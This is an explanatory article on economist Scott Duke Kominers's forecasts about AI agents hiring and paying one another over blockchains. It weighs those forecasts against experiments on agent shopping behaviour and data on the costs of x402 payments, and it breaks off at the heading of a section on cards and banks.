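# Scott Duke Kominers on AI agents as market participants and agent payments

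## Who is Scott Duke Kominers, and what does he expect AI agents to do in markets?

Scott Duke Kominers is an American economist who works on market design, the branch of economics that studies and builds the rules markets use to match participants, set prices and allocate resources. He holds a chair at Harvard Business School and is a research partner at a16z crypto, the arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that invests in cryptocurrency and related businesses. Since 2025 he has argued that AI agents, software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks for someone, will increasingly query, hire and pay one another. He thinks blockchains can supply the common standards they would need to do this.

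Kominers has written little on the subject under his own name. The main part is five paragraphs from June 2025, along with a few related pieces from the same month and a one-page prediction from that December. He seems to have published nothing longer on agents that buy or pay.

### The market designer

In a textbook market, price decides who gets what. Market designers mostly deal with cases where price alone does this badly, or where people don't want price to decide at all. Harvard Business School's publication list has several examples from Kominers. With Mohammad Akbarpour, Eric Budish and Piotr Dworczak, he asked who should get a scarce vaccine first when supply arrives gradually during a pandemic. With Akbarpour and Dworczak, he studied public resources that governments give away or sell below the market price, which wastes some value but can produce a fairer result. A 2025 article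 with John William Hatfield and Richard Lowery examines the high commissions that American real estate agents charge, which are a puzzle for standard theory. Economists call a cost or obstacle like these commissions a friction if it prevents a worthwhile trade or makes it more expensive.

His dissertation, from 2011, was on matching, and a 2024 article of his returns to the field's best-known procedure, deferred acceptance. Applicants propose to their first choice. Each school or employer provisionally keeps the best proposals it has room for and turns down the rest, and the rejected applicants move on to their next choice. The process stops when nobody has a new proposal to make. One of the oldest results about it is that an extra participant on one side leaves everyone on the other side at least as well off as before. (Economists have long used "agent" for any participant in a market. The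 agents in Kominers's forecasts are software.)

According to Coursalytics' *Scott Kominers*, an older biography in a course directory, Kominers works on the underlying theory, looks for new places to apply it, and helps practitioners repair markets that fail.

Kominers's crypto work came later. According to Quartz's *Scott Kominers*, he was once an economic advisor to Calibra, Facebook's digital-wallet unit. By April 2021 he was contributing to a discussion of cryptocurrencies for the commentary site Project Syndicate, whose *Scott Duke Kominers* also lists him as a co-principal investigator of Harvard's Crypto, Fintech, and Web3 Lab. In 2024 he and Steve Kaczynski published *The Everything Token*, a book about NFTs. An NFT is a token that records ownership of one particular thing on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep under common rules so that no single operator controls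 it. Two earlier articles with Jad Esber, on reputation systems and on identity that a user can carry between platforms, are more directly relevant to agents. According to Future's *Scott Kominers*, both appeared in that magazine, which a16z ran.

None of the titles on Harvard's list of Kominers's academic work from early 2024 to March 2025 concerns AI agents as buyers. The closest is probably a March 2025 working paper with Jason Milionis and others, which models how to get honest information from someone whose report nobody can verify, using signals that other participants pick up. Agents in an open market would constantly face that problem, but the paper's motivating case is physical infrastructure that many independent owners run together.

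### How an agent would pay

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) is a full-length economic treatment of AI agents as market participants. It describes agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments to achieve goals for human principals, the people or firms on whose behalf they act. Kominers is not one of the paper's five authors, though it could easily be mistaken for his work because it comes partly from Harvard.

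Suppose a traveler wants to be in Chicago by Tuesday for under $400 and asks an AI agent that pays over a blockchain to book the trip. The agent needs a crypto wallet, software that holds the cryptographic keys for controlling and sending assets. The wallet would probably contain stablecoins so that the traveler's budget doesn't lose value between the search and the purchase. Stablecoins are tokens that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The traveler could also put the money in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that moves assets automatically when its coded conditions are met. These conditions might restrict payments to certain airlines, cap spending at $400, and block payments after Tuesday.

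A payment is programmable when code sets and enforces its amount, timing, recipients or limits. Each limit in the example is a guardrail, a technical bound on what the agent may do. The cap is useful because it holds even if the agent misbehaves, but it doesn't make the agent pick a good flight.

### The forecast

Kominers made his forecast in a16z crypto's *AI x crypto crossovers*, a collection of eleven short pieces from June 2025. He wrote that as AI tools get better at long, multi-step tasks, "AIs will increasingly need to interact with other AIs, independent of human controllers."

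In Kominers's examples, an agent partway through a computation may need to request particular data. It may recruit a statistics bot to develop and run simulations, or an image-generation bot to help with marketing materials. It may also handle a whole transaction for its user, such as finding and booking a plane ticket that fits the user's preferences, or finding and ordering a new book in a favorite genre.

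These examples require rather different markets. When an agent hires a statistics bot, both buyer and seller are software, and the bot may have no bank account, checkout page or company that a buyer could recognize. When an agent books a flight, the seller can be an ordinary airline that has taken card payments for decades. So the ticket and the book are stronger evidence that agents will shop than that they will need a new kind of market to deal with each other.

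In Kominers's forecast, "independent of human controllers" means that nobody approves each step of a task a user has delegated. He is not predicting software that trades on its own account. In the flight and book examples, a user has asked for something, and Kominers praises one company for protections that keep the AI within what its user intended.

In June 2025, Kominers wrote that there were "no established, generalized agent-to-agent markets." One agent could mostly call another only through a purpose-built connection between two programs, or inside a single company's closed system. He wanted open standards instead, so that systems from different builders could work together (interoperability) and systems not yet built could use the same standards later (forwards compatibility).

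The forecast has no date or quantity, so it would be hard to prove wrong. It also rests on a single inference, that more capable agents will deal more with each other. That inference could be wrong, because a more capable agent might need less outside help. A research agent that can write and run its own simulations has no reason to hire a statistics bot. It would still have to go to others for their private data or a seat on a plane. On this view, the data request and the purchases are his strongest examples, and the specialist bots are the most likely to become unnecessary as general-purpose models improve.

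There is now some direct evidence that agents can trade with each other. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic interviewed its staff about things they wanted to sell, then gave each person an agent running on its Claude models. The agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals in Slack channels, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. A more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), closely resembles Kominers's book example. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent onto a trading floor to get them one they would enjoy.

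The agents bargained well but knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic thought this was surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and attributed the market's shortfall mostly to the agents' limited knowledge of people rather than to how they traded. That fits another of Kominers's themes, that AI systems should be able to carry a user's context from one place to another. But both experiments ran among colleagues inside one company, on one company's models. They are good evidence that agents can haggle without supervision, but hardly evidence about an open market of strangers, since they are closed systems of the kind he wanted to move beyond.

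Kominers wrote about agents again in December 2025, this time about their use in research, in a list of 17 predictions from a16z crypto that also ran in a16z's *Big Ideas 2026* (2025). He wrote that consumer AI models could barely follow how he worked in January 2025, but by November he could instruct them much as he would a doctoral student, and they sometimes returned new and correct answers. He expected a style of work he called "agent-wrapping-agent," in which layers of models evaluate earlier models' attempts and extract what is useful. He said he was already writing papers this way. a16z crypto republished the statement, lightly reworded, in *AI in 2026*.

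This is a better reason for agents to deal with other agents than the one he gave in June, because a second model is a useful check on the first even when both have the same skills. His argument about payment is less convincing. Kominers said that such ensembles will need better interoperability and a way to "recognize and properly compensate each model's contribution," and that crypto can help with both, but he didn't explain why. A researcher who runs five models can pay five providers at their posted prices, and it isn't obvious what a finer division of credit would add when all five models work for the same person.

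Neither statement addresses a question his own field would ask, which is who gets a resource when many agents want the same one. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) sorts the main agent protocols by the problem each one solves, and it lists this problem as "Not yet answered." Anthropic's MCP lets an agent reach a resource, x402, from the crypto exchange Coinbase, lets it pay, and ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, covers who the agent is and how it has behaved. Allocating vaccines and school places is exactly this type of problem. Kominers's pieces on agents cover connection, payment and limits, and it is a little odd that someone with his record has so far left allocation out.

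### Who signed what

Readers often see these ideas described as "a16z's view," but a16z rejects that description and attributes the views to the individuals who express them in its disclaimer. Kominers wrote five of the eleven June pieces, three alone and two with a colleague. Guy Wuollet and Matt Gleason wrote three others, on decentralized computing, AI companions and advertising. The table covers the rest, along with the December pieces about agents or about paying for what agents use.

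| Date | Subject | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Context that users carry between AI systems | Kominers |
| June 2025 | Infrastructure and guardrails for dealings between agents | Kominers |
| June 2025 | Blockchain registries for intellectual property | Kominers |
| June 2025 | Proof of personhood | Jay Drain Jr. and Kominers |
| June 2025 | Keeping AI-written software in sync | Sam Broner and Kominers |
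| June 2025 | A universal identity for agents | Broner |
| June 2025 | Micropayments that share revenue with content sources | Liz Harkavy |
| June 2025 | Web crawlers that pay the sites they read | Carra Wu |
| December 2025 | AI for research, and paying each model for its part | Kominers |
| December 2025 | "Know your agent" credentials | Sean Neville, Catena Labs |
| December 2025 | Agents that pay each other instantly through x402 | Christian Crowley and Pyrs Carvolth |
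| December 2025 | Usage-based payment for web content | Harkavy |

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real, unique human, ideally without revealing which one. In the companion podcast from a16z crypto, Broner and Kominers divide the topics in much the same way, with Broner making the case for agent identity and Kominers talking about context. a16z crypto's 2026 article *The missing infrastructure for AI agents* covers identity, payments and user control together. It has no named author in its text, and there is no good reason to credit Kominers with it.

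Several of the most specific proposals about agent payments come from pieces without Kominers's byline. Harkavy described how smart contracts could split a tiny payment among many sources, and Wu proposed that crawlers negotiate with websites over x402. Kominers may well agree with both proposals.

### Interests

a16z crypto makes money when crypto businesses succeed, and Kominers has a post there. Noda (2026), in *a16z's 17 Crypto Predictions for 2026*, puts the firm's crypto assets under management at $7.6 billion and argues that its forecasts and its holdings overlap. (Noda's post appeared on the blog of BlockEden, itself a blockchain business.) The firm's own emphasis has since shifted somewhat. As Tomlin (2026), in *A16z’s crypto predictions aged like milk*, reported, a16z recently dropped the word "crypto" from the name of its flagship crypto fund in favor of "frontier," while saying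 that it would go on investing in crypto.

Kominers also advises companies directly. His homepage lists Quora, koodos and OneChronos, as well as the crypto projects 1337 Skulls and Thingdoms. Quora makes Poe, a service for using and building chatbots, and Kominers cites Poe in his June piece on portable context as an early sign of the trend he describes. The older Coursalytics biography also lists Quora, so he was very likely advising the company when he wrote the June piece. His biography beneath the collection mentions advisory work in general and refers readers to his website for further disclosures, but doesn't name Quora.

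The collection only partly shows which of the companies Kominers names as builders are in a16z's portfolio. The piece on agent infrastructure mentions Halliday, Catena, Skyfire, Coinbase and Nevermined (misspelled "Nevermind"), and the piece on intellectual property mentions Story. Noda lists Coinbase as a portfolio company, but the collection doesn't show whether the other five are. The disclaimer says only that some of the information may come from portfolio companies, and links to a list of investments. Neville, Catena's chief executive, was a guest contributor to the December predictions, which shows a relationship with a16z but not that a16z has a stake in Catena. A cautious reader would treat all six companies as possible holdings.

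Kominers's employer has no bearing on whether agents need open standards or whether a smart contract can cap what an agent spends. He also acknowledges problems that promotional material would leave out. He and Drain admit that proof of personhood has few real-world uses at meaningful scale, and in December he mentioned that people were using layered agents to find new attacks on smart contracts.

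The interests matter more for what Kominers chose to include. He presents all five companies in his agent piece as builders or backers of blockchain systems. He names no bank or card network as an alternative way for agents to pay, so the piece can't show that blockchains would work better. His product descriptions also call for some caution, because a16z says it has not independently verified this kind of information. For example, Kominers cites no test of his claim that Halliday's protocol keeps an AI within its user's intent.

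## Which market frictions does he expect agents to remove or create?

In a16z crypto's June 2025 collection, Kominers described four frictions that hinder trade by or between AI systems. Agents can't easily hire agents from other companies. Users have to explain themselves again whenever they change AI system. Custom software that AI writes often can't exchange data with other software, a problem he described with Sam Broner, an investor at a16z crypto. Licensing creative work is slow and expensive. AI eases some of these problems, makes others worse, and largely causes the software problem.

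### Hiring an agent from another company

Kominers expects agents to hire one another, but an agent can only hire a specialist it can reach. He attributed the difficulty of reaching specialists to closed interfaces and a general lack of standard architecture. A cheap, capable specialist may get no work because nobody has connected it to the agents that need it.

Suppose a family wants a week in Lisbon with a grandmother who uses a wheelchair. Their AI travel agent looks for an agent that specializes in accessible travel, and three companies offer one. Without shared standards there is no common directory, so the travel agent can use only the specialists its developer connected in advance. Even if the developer has heard of all three, each needs its own connection. One takes a form with fixed fields, none of them for the width of a wheelchair. Another takes free text. The third works only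 inside its maker's app, so the travel agent can't send it a request. The first two agents' offers are hard to compare, because one company charges $5 for a list of hotels and the other takes 4% of the hotel bill for a day-by-day plan.

With shared standards, the travel agent searches one directory and finds all three specialists. It sends them the same brief and gets back three offers that list price, contents and delivery time in the same fields. Shared standards save more work as the market grows. Linking 50 travel agents to 200 specialists takes 10,000 connections if every pair needs its own, but only 250 if each developer builds one connection to a common standard.

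A shared format doesn't show which offer is best, though. A specialist can fill in "step-free access: yes" for a hotel with three steps at the door. Quality also has more than one dimension. In *E-Commerce Bench*, 18 frontier models each ran a simulated online shop for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning a stake of 100,000 into 1,431,425, but it came 16th at avoiding fraud. A buyer that ranked the models by earnings would have missed that weakness.

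Companies may also have good reasons to stay closed. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform provides for use on its own site, as a bowling alley lends out shoes. A platform that provides the agent can steer customers toward the options it prefers and make it harder for them to leave, and it may even refuse to deal with outside agents. Kominers treats closed systems mainly as a problem of missing standards, but a platform that profits from being closed has little reason to adopt even a good open standard.

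### Starting again with every AI system

Kominers wrote that context, the background information relevant to an interaction, matters to many AI applications at least as much as data does. Ideally, an AI system would remember a user's projects, communication style and preferred programming languages. In practice, people often have to supply these details again in a new chat, and they can rarely take them to another company's product. A business may likewise build a bot with information about the whole company but be unable to use that information in its other AI systems.

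The trade this friction prevents is usually a switch to another supplier. A programmer who has used one assistant for a year may stay with it even when a rival is slightly better or cheaper, because teaching the rival everything the current assistant has learned would take days. Economists call this a switching cost, and it lets the existing supplier charge more than it otherwise could.

Kominers wants the key parts of a user's context to be lasting digital assets that any AI system can load at the start of a session. He thought games were a natural first use, since a player's difficulty level and key bindings could carry over between games, but he expected more value in learning and professional work such as coding. He also suggested that people could license their expertise in this form while keeping custody of their data. On the chatbot service Poe, users can already rent their custom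 bots to each other.

An AI assistant that remembers more saves its user from repeating things, but the user also loses more by leaving. Switching costs therefore probably rise as assistants improve, unless users can take the memory with them.

For shopping at least, an agent that the user brings along is a simpler solution than a shared layer of context. Shahidi and colleagues point out that such an agent carries the user's instructions and data from site to site. The shops don't need to import anything. The user still depends on the agent's maker, however, so the lock-in moves from the shop to the maker, and Kominers's proposal would still be useful there.

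Neither approach helps with preferences that nobody has recorded. Shahidi and colleagues separate two ways an agent can fail to learn what a person wants: the person can't state it fully, or the agent misunderstands what they said. They expect the problem to grow with the number of things that matter to the person. A home seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting time, safety, layout and a dozen other things. The book-trading agents in Anthropic's experiment also knew too little about people's preferences after a five-minute chat, and an export file from that chat would have held no more information.

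Portable context could also cost its owner money. If an agent tells a hotel that its user must be in Lisbon on Friday and has paid $300 a night before, the hotel has learned what it can charge. Shahidi and colleagues think richer information about preferences could improve the match between products and people, but could also let firms charge some people more. They expect agents to hold some information back for this reason. Kominers's point about custody covers who keeps the data, but not what a seller can work out once an agent has shared some of it.

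### Custom software that can't work together

"Vibe coding" means building software by telling an AI model in ordinary language what the program should do. In Kominers and Broner's example, a large company might once have paid a consultancy such as Deloitte millions to adapt its Salesforce software, but an engineer can now vibe code a custom screen for viewing sales data in a weekend.

When custom software is cheap to make, incompatible formats multiply. Two vibe-coded programs that do the same job may work differently inside and produce differently structured output. Suppose a wholesaler and ten shops each build their own stock tool. If every tool has to exchange data with every other, there are 55 pairs to reconcile, compared with none if they all used the same off-the-shelf product. An automatic reorder might fail because the wholesaler's tool can't read a shop's stock list. Kominers and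 Broner also point to a maintenance problem, which is that programs depend on other people's code libraries. When a library changes, a program can break or become insecure without its owner knowing that it used the library.

They propose "synchrony layers," shared components that developers would build into custom programs. These components would update continuously so the programs stay compatible. Contributors would own part of the layer and earn rewards for improving it. They compare the owners' incentives to Microsoft's interest in not corrupting the .docx format.

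One objection is that the AI model that wrote a program in a weekend can probably write a converter in an afternoon. Kominers and Broner partly anticipate this when they write that AI alone doesn't give anyone a reason to build and maintain the links. Their point is fair for links that many people share and nobody owns, but weaker for the wholesaler, which loses sales when the shops can't reorder and so has good reason to pay for ten converters. Maintenance seems to merit more attention than formats, since an owner who doesn't know about a dependency won't pay anyone to watch it.

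### Licensing creative work

Suppose a small game studio wants to use an illustrator's characters in AI-generated scenes, and the illustrator would accept $20. Finding the illustrator, agreeing on terms and paying an intermediary might cost $200, so they make no deal. The studio either does without the characters or uses them anyway and hopes the illustrator doesn't notice. Kominers attributed this to a system that relies on costly intermediaries and on enforcement after the fact. He thinks that system can't keep up with AI that absorbs a work instantly and produces variations with a click.

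Kominers proposes open public registries where creators record what they own and software can read the terms and take out a license directly. He thinks this would support businesses that earn money from derivative works, which many current businesses try to prevent. His examples include Story, a blockchain for registering and licensing intellectual property, and Emergence, a science-fiction franchise whose fans help create its characters while a registry on Story tracks who made what. He acknowledges that people have reason to be skeptical because the first two eras of the web and the AI boom have often weakened the protection of intellectual property.

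An agent could make the $20 license worthwhile by finding the owner and completing the terms for a few cents. But AI also makes unlicensed copying easier, and a registry doesn't stop a studio that never checks it. A provenance record that nobody can alter proves that someone registered a drawing on a certain date, but not that the same person drew it. A thief who registers first gets an equally permanent record.

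### Congestion and hidden prices

Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak, Benjamin Manning, Andrey Fradkin and John Horton start instead from the costs of using markets, such as learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. (Fradkin works for Amazon, though the paper gives the views as the writers' own.) The "Coasean" in their title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that these costs shape how people organize firms. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do all of this work at very low cost. An agent could bargain with many sellers at once and start negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

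This overlaps with Kominers's list of search and communication frictions, and his registries are a way to make contracting easier. The main difference is that Kominers asks why an agent can't reach or understand a trading partner, while Shahidi and colleagues also ask what happens to the market when every agent can. They identify two new frictions that Kominers doesn't discuss in his June or December pieces.

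Congestion is what happens when cheap requests use up someone else's attention. Their example is job applications:

1. A tailored cover letter used to take an applicant an hour or two, so people applied mainly for jobs they wanted.
2. An agent writes the letter for almost nothing, and it becomes sensible for each applicant to apply everywhere.
3. The employer gets 2,000 applications where it used to get 60, say, and has to pay for the extra screening.
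4. A tailored letter no longer shows real interest, so the employer has more to read and learns less from each one.

Each applicant acts reasonably, but the employer bears the cost, which economists call an externality. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or limits, such as a charge for each social media post. They also cite a feature from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge AI crawlers for access. In the closest piece in a16z crypto's collection, Carra Wu complains that websites pay to serve uninvited bots and reports that the share of the top 10,000 sites barring AI crawlers rose from about 9% in July 2024 to 37%.

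Shared standards could make congestion worse. Once all 200 travel specialists accept the same brief, the Lisbon family's agent can send it to all of them as easily as to three. Then 200 specialists prepare quotes and 199 waste their effort, unless someone charges for quotes. So removing the friction Kominers describes may well produce the congestion that Shahidi and colleagues describe.

If agents can compare every price, a seller with a higher price loses sales at once. It can respond by cutting the price or by obfuscating it, which means making it harder to compare. A hotel might reduce its room rate from $150 to $120 and add a $40 "resort fee" that appears only at the last step of checkout. An agent that sorts by room rate would then rank this hotel ahead of a cheaper one that charges $150 with no added fee. A better agent could go through every checkout to find the full price, but the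 hotel could then make its fees depend on the dates, the payment method or the number of guests. Each round uses more computing power and gives the buyer more ways to misjudge the price. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the early internet to remove price differences between sellers, but it mostly didn't.

They are more optimistic about advertising and think sophisticated agents would probably resist nudges and ads that carry no information. The experimental evidence on this is mixed at best.

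### What agents buy

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop where an agent sees eight products in two rows of four and buys one. They took the listings from Amazon in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. In the October 2025 version, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a generic request to choose something suitable for a typical person. For the main test, they randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges 500 times per category, so they could measure the effect of each separately.

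The models differed in which products they chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time. Choices could also be very concentrated, and some stapler brands never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially and the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row, so a seller could lose customers overnight without changing anything.

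Allouah and colleagues estimated the effects with a conditional logit, a standard model in which each product gets a score and its chance of selection rises with that score relative to the others. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.9 and raises a 10% chance to 24.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same badge raises it to 42.6%. A "Sponsored" tag lowers the 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%, so the models discounted advertising, as Shahidi and colleagues expected. But they gave a lot of weight to the platform's own endorsement, and the platform decides which products receive it.

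Sellers could exploit this. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of the cases, but the gains in the rest were large, up to 23.6 percentage points for an iPhone cover when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer.

The test most relevant to Kominers replaced the web page with a plain structured list of product data, like the feed an open standard for agents might provide. The agents could read every product in this format, but position and badges still affected their choices. Telling them to ignore position did little to reduce its effect.

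These models are now old, but later evidence looks similar in most respects. A poster on the same study by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again finds that choices and position effects differ across models. In Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had different leading products in 33 of 121 comparable categories. For AI sandboxes, Sol picked Modal under all six phrasings of the question and Astra picked E2B under all six. Agreement between models can also be a concern, because it puts competitors of the favored product at a disadvantage. In 28 of 161 categories, Latent Space found one dominant first choice across every frontier model it surveyed.

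Wadi and Ma (2026) give some reason to think position bias is fixable. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, they found it mostly when models used less reasoning effort, and concluded that the attributes on display may matter more than placement. Other biases may be harder to remove. The MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 agents and found that order, ratings, prices and nudges largely determined the agents' choices, while humans were far less sensitive to such signals. These agents were close to the opposite of the rational shoppers that Shahidi and colleagues hope for.

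### When agents trade with agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used agents for both buyers and sellers, whereas in the mock shop only the buyer was an agent. The simulated market, which Microsoft released as open-source software, had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay. It had to ask restaurants, for instance, whether they had both the right dish and outdoor seating.

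Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. They set the value at twice the average price of the items the customer wanted, or at zero if anything the customer wanted was missing. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who gets everything for $18 gains $22. A customer who wanted outdoor seating and pays $18 for the same meal at a restaurant without it loses $18.

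The market had none of the closed systems that Kominers complains about. Any agent could find and message any other, and new agents could look up which actions the market allowed. When search gave them the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With ordinary keyword search, the proprietary models still did better than a shopper who took the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and never asked about amenities. This supports Kominers's view that connected agents can create value, because the agents gained by asking questions that the listings didn't answer.

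When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to a hundred in the larger restaurant market, total gains to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its results. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that didn't improve its results either. All the models also strongly favored the first proposal they received, which gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality.

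Most of Kominers's piece on agents is about connection, though he never claims it is the main obstacle to trade between them. Both experiments assumed that agents could already connect, so they can't show that connection is unimportant, but they do suggest it is the easier part. A restaurant in the Microsoft market would have gained more from a faster reply than from a better menu, and another open protocol wouldn't change that.

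A marketplace might keep early proposals from having an advantage by making buyers' agents wait for all the proposals before paying. Deferred acceptance, a matching procedure Kominers has studied, has a similar effect. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could also bring deferred acceptance to markets where it has been impractical, since an AI model could turn a paragraph about someone's tastes into a ranking of thousands of options, which would be too tedious for a person to write.

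## Why does he think agents need blockchains and programmable payments?

Kominers thinks agents need blockchains mainly because companies will find it hard to close off a blockchain later. He wrote much less about payment. His June 2025 piece on agents has only one sentence on it, which names three companies whose systems let one agent pay another without human involvement.

### The argument from openness

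Kominers never sets out the whole argument in one place, but his contributions to a16z crypto's June collection add up to four steps:

1. Agents from many makers will have to deal with each other, so they need common standards.
2. A company that owns a standard can later close it or charge more for it.
3. Blockchain protocols are public and anyone can build on them, so using one commits a developer to interoperability.
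4. People who build new kinds of agents later can therefore count on joining the same network.

In their piece on proof of personhood, Kominers and Drain warn that issuers of centralized IDs can "revoke access, impose fees, or abet surveillance." Kominers makes his strongest claim about portable context, calling blockchains "potentially the only solution" that is forwards compatible and commits its builders to interoperability. He is more cautious about agents, saying only that blockchains can help protocols establish open standards.

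The economic idea is commitment. Suppose a company runs a free directory of travel agents, and 200 specialists rebuild their software around it. The company can then demand 10% of every booking, because leaving would be expensive for the specialists. Specialists who expect this may never join. A company that could give up its power to change the terms might therefore attract more of them.

But agents can connect without the network being open. In an open network, any assistant could contact any business's agent, as any browser can open any website. A few large companies could instead give people free assistants and decide which other agents those assistants may deal with, as app store owners choose which apps to carry. In March 2025, for example, Meta launched free agents for businesses on Facebook and Instagram, and only people on Meta's platforms could reach them.

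The operator of a closed network can keep out frauds, make good agents easier to find and insure users against mistakes. But it can also charge high fees, and someone who uses one company's assistant at home and another's at work may find that the two can't coordinate. An open network avoids these problems, but many companies have to agree on its standards and find some other way to establish trust. Tiny payments between agents could become common in either kind of network, so their growth wouldn't show that open networks were winning.

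### Open standards without a blockchain

Several open standards already connect agents without a blockchain. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different makers exchange messages. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides a way to check that a user authorized an agent's purchase. At a Federal Reserve payments conference, a Google speaker described AP2 as an open standard developed with Coinbase and about 100 other partners.

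For sending messages, these standards do what Kominers describes. Someone who builds an agent in 2028 can read the published specification and follow it. The web is a good example of forwards compatibility. In 1997, web engineers reserved code 402 for online payments that weren't yet practical, according to Visa's summary of its research with the data company Artemis. The x402 payment protocol put the code to use in 2025.

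Even x402 relies on a foundation as well as a blockchain to stay open. Coinbase and Cloudflare incubated the standard, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects, now manages it. Handing a standard to a foundation is another way for a company to give up control over it.

But a published specification doesn't keep shared records. If one company's database holds everyone's balances and reputations, that company can shut people out even though the message format is open. A blockchain has an advantage here because no single operator controls the record. Kominers's argument is therefore stronger for money, ownership records and portable context than for agents that only need to exchange messages.

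He also praises blockchains for often being easier to upgrade, but that can weaken commitment, because people who can easily change a protocol can also change its fees. For shared software, he and Broner propose spreading ownership among the users, who would suffer if the protocol got worse. That helps, but existing owners could still vote to charge newcomers.

### Rival blockchains

A blockchain gives agents a common network only if they use the same one or can move easily between several. Agents already pay on Base (Coinbase's blockchain), Solana and Polygon, among others, and both Stripe and Google have backed new ones. Andrew McCormick of Chainlink Labs expects AI to make new blockchains cheaper to create, which would increase the need for interoperability, according to The Block's *'Star Wars vibes:' Chainlink's McCormick sees AI agents, robots driving blockchain transactions* (2026).

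So far, the public blockchains don't look much like silos. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Coinbase's catalog of services that take x402 payments. Of the 10,681 listings that accepted payment on Solana, 99.7% also accepted it on Base. Two bulk publishers account for most of the catalog, so this overlap is better evidence that supporting two blockchains is easy than that many real sellers do it.

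In a16z crypto's December 2025 predictions, general partner Ali Yahya argued that private blockchains lock users in because moving to another chain can reveal who they are: "Bridging tokens is easy, bridging secrets is hard." He expects a handful of private chains to take most of the market. A user's context is largely information the user would want to keep private, so Kominers makes his strongest claim about interoperability for the kind of data where his colleague expects lock-in.

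### Buying something with x402

Suppose the family planning a week in Lisbon wants to know whether a hotel's doors are wide enough for the grandmother's wheelchair, and a data service sells the measurements for 2 cents. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, a study from the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, describes how x402 works. The family's travel agent would go through these steps:

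1. The agent asks the service's server for the measurements.
2. The server replies with code 402, "Payment Required," and states the price and payment terms.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to transfer 2 cents in stablecoins to the seller. No money has moved yet.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorization attached.
5. A facilitator, a service that processes x402 payments, checks the authorization, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee, known as gas.
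6. The server delivers the measurements.

The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and the seller doesn't need one with a card processor. Kominers's colleagues build on this. Broner wants every agent to have a portable identity that doubles as a wallet, so that anyone who finds the agent also knows how to pay it. Christian Crowley and Pyrs Carvolth imagine software with built-in payment rules and limits. Liz Harkavy wants smart contracts to split payments among sources, and the contracts could even pay those sources after a sale.

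In practice the system depends on a few companies. In *Who Pays the Agent?*, a summary of a report by the crypto firm Keyrock, Harvey writes that 98.6% of x402 payments are made in the stablecoin USDC, so agent payments depend on the reserves, legal standing and technology of its issuer, Circle. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments on Base. Unlike in a closed network, anyone may set up a rival facilitator, but this openness hasn't prevented concentration.

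### What a 2-cent purchase costs

Harvey compares a fixed card fee of roughly 30 cents with a blockchain fee of $0.0001, or 0.01 cents. The blockchain figure looks too low for Base. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $355,583 in gas for 136.7 million payments, or 0.26 cents each. Bitquery found in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) that gas was about a fifth of the median payment on Base in August, which works out to 0.12 cents. The table applies these figures to the door measurements and ignores any percentage fee on cards.

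| Way of paying | Cost of processing 2 cents | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Card, one purchase at a time | 30 cents | 1,500% |
| Card, 100 purchases charged together | 0.3 cents | 15% |
| x402, at Harvey's fee | 0.01 cents | 0.5% |
| x402, from Bitquery's August data | 0.12 cents | 6% |
| x402, from Ling and colleagues' data | 0.26 cents | 13% |

Putting a single 2-cent purchase on a card is impractical, but grouping 100 of them brings the cost close to the higher estimate for x402. Grouping works when a buyer returns to the same seller, or when an intermediary collects purchases from many sellers. It doesn't help an agent that buys once from a stranger, the kind of purchase Kominers's open market would make common.

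The facilitator currently pays the gas, so the agent and the seller don't have to. This arrangement may not last. Bitquery found only one processor charging a fee on any of the five blockchains it compared, and that processor earned $59,295 in August.

### The case for cards and banks

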